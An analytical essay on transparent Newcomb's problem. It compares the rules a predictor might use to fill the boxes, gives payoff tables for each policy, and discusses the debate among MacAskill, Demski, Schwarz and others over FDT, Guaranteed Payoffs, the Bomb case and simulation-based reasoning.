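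Checking whether the box is full exactly when the agent in fact one-boxes doesn't separate the four rules either, since under all of them this holds for every policy except the contrarian.

The rules differ in how a contrarian spoils the predictor's record. In Yudkowsky's essay, everyone who took both boxes in the first 100 games found box B empty. Under the empty-box and at-least-one-case rules, a contrarian takes both boxes and gets the million. An accurate predictor was supposed to prevent this, so these rules have the weaker claim to describe one. Under the full-box and both-cases rules, the contrarian instead takes only box B and gets nothing, and no one ever leaves with $1,001,000.

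The both-cases rule preserves more of the original conflict than the full-box rule does. The dominance argument for two-boxing is that the extra $1,000 is worth taking whether box B is full or empty. Under the both-cases rule, an agent who would take it in either case doesn't get the million. Under the full-box rule, the predictor can still fill box B for an agent who would take the $1,000 when box B is empty. One LessWrong commenter also found the both-cases rule closer to the original, but only by an intuition they couldn't quite articulate.

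Published versions of the problem tend to use the full-box rule. Gary Drescher, Yudkowsky and Soares, and MacDermott and colleagues all use it, and *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) uses it to compare how agents following different decision theories fare. But MacDermott and colleagues cite papers by Gauthier (1989) and Arntzenius (2008) as examples of the unconditional version. Showing the agent the prediction forces a choice of rule that the opaque problem does not require, although the 2020 paper describes letting the agent see the prediction as the only change from the original problem.

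The full-box rule isolates the question of whether to leave $1,000 behind when the million is in plain sight. That makes it a good test case for comparing decision theories, but not the only faithful translation. Someone who would one-box on a full box and take the $1,000 when the box is empty follows an optimal policy under the full-box rule, but gives up $999,000 with the same policy under the both-cases rule.

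## Why an agent might leave an empty box with nothing

Suppose an agent who always one-boxes finds box B empty. It can take both boxes and leave with $1,000, or take only box B and leave with nothing. Although it knows both outcomes, and nothing it does now can put money in box B, it keeps to its policy and takes only box B.

If the predictor is perfect, an agent with the best policy never faces this choice, because it always finds box B full. So suppose that in 1% of games a fault reverses the filling, leaving box B empty when the rule requires $1,000,000 and full when the rule requires nothing. Under the full-box rule, the conformist still does best and takes the $1,000 when B is empty, so an agent has no reason to leave with nothing.

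The average payoffs under the other rules are:

| Policy | Both-cases rule | Empty-box rule | At-least-one-case rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | $990,000 | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Conformist | $10,990 | $10,990 | $990,010 |
| Always two-box | $11,000 | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| Contrarian | $10,010 | $990,990 | $990,990 |

Under the both-cases rule, always one-boxing is by far the best policy, but it leaves the agent with $0 in one game in a hundred. The conformist differs from this agent only in taking the $1,000 when B is empty, and it averages $979,010 less per game. Under the empty-box rule, the contrarian does best, but it also gets $0 in one game in a hundred. The contrarian also does best under the at-least-one-case rule, but the conformist averages only $980 less and never leaves with nothing.

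Always one-boxing can be the best policy even if the agent often finds the box empty and leaves with nothing. Under the both-cases rule, it is the best policy whenever the predictor correctly decides whether to fill the box more than 50.05% of the time. At 60% accuracy, an agent who always one-boxes gets nothing in 40% of games but still averages $600,000, compared with $401,000 for an agent who always two-boxes.

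### The argument for keeping to the policy

Someone choosing a policy before the game would choose the one with the highest average payoff. Under the both-cases rule, that policy is to always one-box, and an agent can have the high average only if it really would leave the $1,000 when box B is empty. Planning to one-box but take both boxes if box B turns out to be empty is the conformist policy, and the predictor will foresee it.

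This reasoning appeals to people with no stake in FDT. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz describes an undergraduate class in which few of the one-boxers reasoned as EDT does. Instead, they argued that committing to one-boxing makes the predictor likely to put in the million, and many agreed that the argument also applies when both boxes are transparent.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *"Fake Options" in Newcomb's Problem* advised the agent to one-box even when the box is empty, whether it thinks that the predictor has made a mistake, that it is hallucinating or that it is in a simulation. If the agent can manage that, the commenter wrote, "you never actually have to". This is true if the predictor is perfect and follows the both-cases rule. If the predictor has a 1% error rate, the agent will have to take the empty box in one game out of a hundred, on average.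 Under the full-box rule, taking only the empty box gives up $1,000 for no benefit.

In *Good and Real*, Gary Drescher defended leaving the $1,000, using what he calls the dual-simulation version of the problem. On LessWrong, he told the reader who had raised the conformist's case that the predictor need not run the agent's procedure on only one set of information, and pointed to the dual-simulation version. The two simulations must therefore differ in what the agent sees, with a full box in one and an empty box in the other. He also wrote that the large reward depends on the agent's willingness to forfeit the small sum. That fits the both-cases rule, because under the at-least-one-case rule an agent who one-boxes on a full box would get the million without forfeiting anything.

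In Drescher's version, the agent has to deduce that a random event left box B empty. An agent that knows it one-boxes in both simulations can deduce this, because box B would otherwise be full.

Drescher compared his case with counterfactual mugging, a problem devised by Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong contributor. In a version with sums that match the boxes, a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for $1,000. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $1,000,000, but only if she predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the agent knows it. An agent who pays in this situation averages $499,500 a game, and one who refuses averages nothing.

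Drescher thought Nesov's problem illustrated the point more cleanly because it needs only one simulation and the predictor tells the agent how the coin fell. Drescher and Nesov both argued that the agent should keep using the probabilities from before the toss. They also noted that paying is easier to justify if the coin is quantum and every outcome happens in some branch of the universe, because giving up $1,000 in one branch then yields a real $1 million in another. But they meant the argument to hold for an ordinary coin too.

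Nesov's coin bet matches the boxes exactly if chance can only empty box B, never fill it. Suppose chance empties the box in 1% of games and the predictor follows the both-cases rule in the rest. Compared with a conformist, an agent who always one-boxes gets $1,000 less in that 1% of games and $999,000 more in the other 99%, which is a far better bet than Nesov's. If chance reverses the filling instead, the match is looser, because a conformist would have found box B full in those same games and would never have had to decide what to do about an empty box.

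### MacAskill's bomb

William MacAskill objects in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that FDT can recommend an option that is certain to be worse. Under his principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, an agent that is certain of its situation and of each act's payoff should choose the act with the highest payoff. Leaving box A behind when box B is visibly empty violates this principle.

In his higher-stakes example, Bomb, you must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take that box you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you to see which box you would take. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted you would take Right, and otherwise kept Left empty. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion. In a note, she explains that she predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left.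 You are the last person in the universe, with a happy life ahead of you, and nobody will ever predict your actions again.

According to MacAskill, FDT recommends Left. If your algorithm outputs "Left" now, it also output "Left" in the simulation, so there would be no bomb and you would save $100. CDT and EDT both recommend Right.

Like the unconditional version of the transparent boxes, Bomb doesn't specify what the simulated agent sees. One commenter on MacAskill's post worked through both possibilities. If the simulated agent sees no bomb, it naturally takes Left. A bomb can then appear only by mistake, and taking Right has no effect on the prediction, so UDT also recommends Right and there is no disagreement. If the simulated agent does see a bomb, its response determines whether the predictor puts one there. MacAskill's argument needs this second reading, because an algorithm is only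 guaranteed to give the same output when it receives the same input.

On that reading, Bomb closely resembles the empty-box rule. The bomb corresponds to the empty box, and taking Left corresponds to one-boxing. In both cases, the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing the bomb or the empty box, and uses that forecast to decide whether to place the bomb or leave the box empty. Bomb is simpler because when there is no bomb, Left is free and everyone takes it, so it has no equivalent of the extra $1,000 that tempts an agent who sees a full box.

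Even on this reading, an agent should take Left under FDT only if it would have accepted the gamble beforehand. Being willing to take Left despite a bomb saves $100 almost every time, with a one in a trillion trillion risk of burning to death. That is a good bet only if the agent values avoiding such a death at less than about $10²⁶. An agent who wouldn't accept any risk of burning to save any amount of money would take Right under FDT as well.

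Another commenter complained that Bomb exploits people's poor intuitions about tiny probabilities of terrible outcomes. Most people would refuse to press a button that paid $100 with the same minute risk of burning to death, and that has nothing to do with FDT. The commenter suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. The transparent boxes are already a case like this, because the agent loses only $1,000. Giving up that money still violates Guaranteed Payoffs, so the objection applies even without the bomb, though it has much less intuitive force.

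Guaranteed Payoffs also forbids leaving box A when box B is full and paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, a case that several commenters raised against MacAskill. Anyone who would do either has rejected the principle and needs some other reason to take the $1,000 when B is empty.

### Two standards for judging a choice

Schwarz makes a similar complaint using a case of blackmail, in which you can avoid ruin by paying the blackmailer $1, once. FDT recommends refusing, if the blackmailer is reliable enough, because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz calls this advice insane, because you are already being blackmailed and can no longer choose to avoid it. He applies the same reasoning to the transparent boxes, saying that an agent who sees nothing in the right-hand box does better by following CDT. That is true under the both-cases and empty-box rules, but under the full-box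 rule an FDT agent also takes the $1,000 and does equally well.

Abram Demski, a decision theory researcher who had commented on a draft of MacAskill's post, replied that FDT should be judged by the probabilities that define the problem, before the agent sees anything. By that measure, the odds are a trillion trillion to one that an agent who would take Left does better than one who would take Right. Demski compared MacAskill to a gambler who loses a bet with those odds in his favor and then calls the bet irrational. Another commenter, Vaniver, compared the objection to mocking the passengers of a crashed plane for having boarded.

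These comparisons leave out the hard part of the case, which is that the agent can see the box is empty and can still take the $1,000. The gambler and the passengers chose before they knew the outcome. Vaniver had a better example, a bet on a fair coin at two to one in the agent's favour. The agent can refuse to pay if it loses, but the other party pays when the agent wins only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after a loss. An agent who pays its losses gains an average of 50 cents per dollar staked. An agent who follows Guaranteed Payoffs refuses to pay after losing, so it never collects when it wins.

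MacAskill objected to the appeal to prior probabilities with an example about sandwiches. Suppose you once expected to prefer avocado, but have since tasted both and found that you prefer hummus. He says that your earlier beliefs would have you choose avocado, which is absurd. Demski replied that the best policy by those earlier beliefs is to eat whichever you turn out to prefer. A policy can give different responses to different observations, and it should whenever that gives a better result. The contrarian policy, which is best under the empty-box rule, depends entirely on what the agent sees.

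Demski also described the disagreement in terms of game theory. The problem can be drawn as a tree that branches at each chance event and each of the agent's choices. A strategy is optimal if it has the highest average payoff from the start of the tree. Game theorists often also require each choice to be best from the point where the agent makes it, which they call subgame-optimality. UDT drops this requirement, while CDT's advice in Bomb amounts to keeping it.

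The two sides therefore need different information about a problem. Suppose someone puts $1,000 in one box and nothing in another, with no predictor involved. A CDT agent regards this as the same decision as facing an empty box B, but an FDT agent regards it as a different decision and takes the $1,000. Demski's principle is that anyone who states a decision problem should specify how agents come to be in it. For the transparent boxes, that means stating the filling rule.

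Schwarz thinks that how a situation came about is generally irrelevant to which choice is right. In a comment below his post, he proposed testing theories by their results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems arose. If a CDT agent and an agent who always one-boxes each face an empty box, the CDT agent gets $1,000 and the one-boxer gets nothing. If each plays from the beginning under the both-cases rule, with the 1% error, the CDT agent averages $11,000 and the one-boxer averages $990,000. Both sides accept these results but disagree about which comparison measures rationality, and Schwarz concedes that he cannot prove his test is the better one.

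MacAskill suggests evaluating acts and dispositions separately, each by its own effects. On this view, which he calls global CDT, the best disposition to have under the both-cases rule is to leave the $1,000, but leaving it is still the wrong act. This keeps much of FDT's appeal without treating giving up the $1,000 as rational. However, an agent that always does the right act cannot get the million, because the predictor will foresee that it would take the $1,000 when the other box is empty. To get the million, the agent would first have to make itself into one that sometimes acts wrongly.

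Demski rejects the separation. He thinks the best decision procedures should follow the best policies, and the best policies should take the best actions. He adds that CDT and EDT agents choosing a procedure for later problems would often choose FDT over their own theory, whereas an FDT agent would keep FDT. This is a strong reason to adopt FDT in advance. But it doesn't show that MacAskill is mistaken about the act, because he already accepts that the best disposition can produce wrong acts.

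### Could the agent be in the simulation?

Another reply is that an agent who accepts the causal standard may not know whether it is real or simulated. If the predictor simulates the agent, then an agent looking at the boxes may be the simulated one, and its choice can cause the predictor to fill the real box. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested an early version of this in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, as a way to one-box without believing that the future affects the past. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* develops the argument for CDT agents.

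In *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem*, Dawn Drescher puts the chance of being in a simulation at two in three when the predictor runs two simulations, because the agent faces the boxes twice in simulation and once for real and cannot tell which time this is. But that is the chance before the agent looks at box B. What it sees changes the odds, because one simulation shows a full box and the other an empty one.

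If an agent always one-boxes and the predictor is perfect, the agent's real box is always full, so if it sees an empty box, it must be in the simulation. If it sees a full box, it has a one in two chance of being in the simulation. An agent who always two-boxes sees an empty box once in the simulation and once in reality, so when it sees one, its chance of being in the simulation is also one in two. The probability depends on the agent's own policy, which it may still be deciding.

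A CDT agent doesn't need to settle that question first. Suppose the predictor follows the both-cases rule, and the agent expects to one-box on a full box and cares about the real player's winnings. Leaving the $1,000 gains the real player at least $999,000 if the agent is in the simulation, and costs $1,000 if the agent is the real player. Leaving it is therefore the better choice if the chance of being simulated is above 0.1%, and even the agent who always two-boxes puts that chance at 50%. Guaranteed Payoffs no longer applies, because the agent doesn't know what the result of its act will be.

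In every 100 games with the 1% error, an agent who always one-boxes sees an empty box 100 times in simulation and once for real. When it sees one, it can therefore be 99% confident that the $1,000 in front of it is not real money. Under the full-box rule, if the only simulation shows a full box, an agent that sees an empty box knows it is not simulated and should take the $1,000. So the simulation argument gives the same advice about the empty box as comparing policies does.

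Stuart Armstrong, another LessWrong contributor, used this argument on Bomb. He said that if the simulated agent reads the note, you should go Left, because you are almost certainly a simulation. But you are almost certainly a simulation only if you would go Left. If you would go Right, the chance is about one in two, because the predictor almost always places a real bomb.

The argument fails for an agent who cares only about what happens to itself. The commenter who asked what the simulation sees pointed out that if such an agent is simulated, its choice makes no difference to it, since the simulation ends as soon as it chooses. If it is real, Left will kill it, so it should take Right. By the same reasoning, it should take the $1,000 from beside an empty box. UDT cannot represent such preferences, because it ranks whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me".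 Someone replied that even a selfish person would want to commit, before looking, to taking Left. The commenter answered that a person who had made no such commitment could still reasonably take Right, and the person who had replied agreed.

The argument also requires the predictor to run something that could be the agent. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* contends that any reliable predictor almost certainly does, because an agent could defeat the forecast by using any process the predictor failed to reproduce. That is plausible for an agent trying to be unpredictable, but a predictor can read a two-line program that always one-boxes and predict its choice without running it. If an agent that simple saw an empty box, the box would be real and empty because of an error, so the case for leaving the $1,000 would rest on the policy argument alone.

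Schwarz replied to a similar suggestion about blackmail by saying he was sure he was the real version of himself. This certainty doesn't help much against a predictor who does simulate him, since an accurate simulation would be just as sure.
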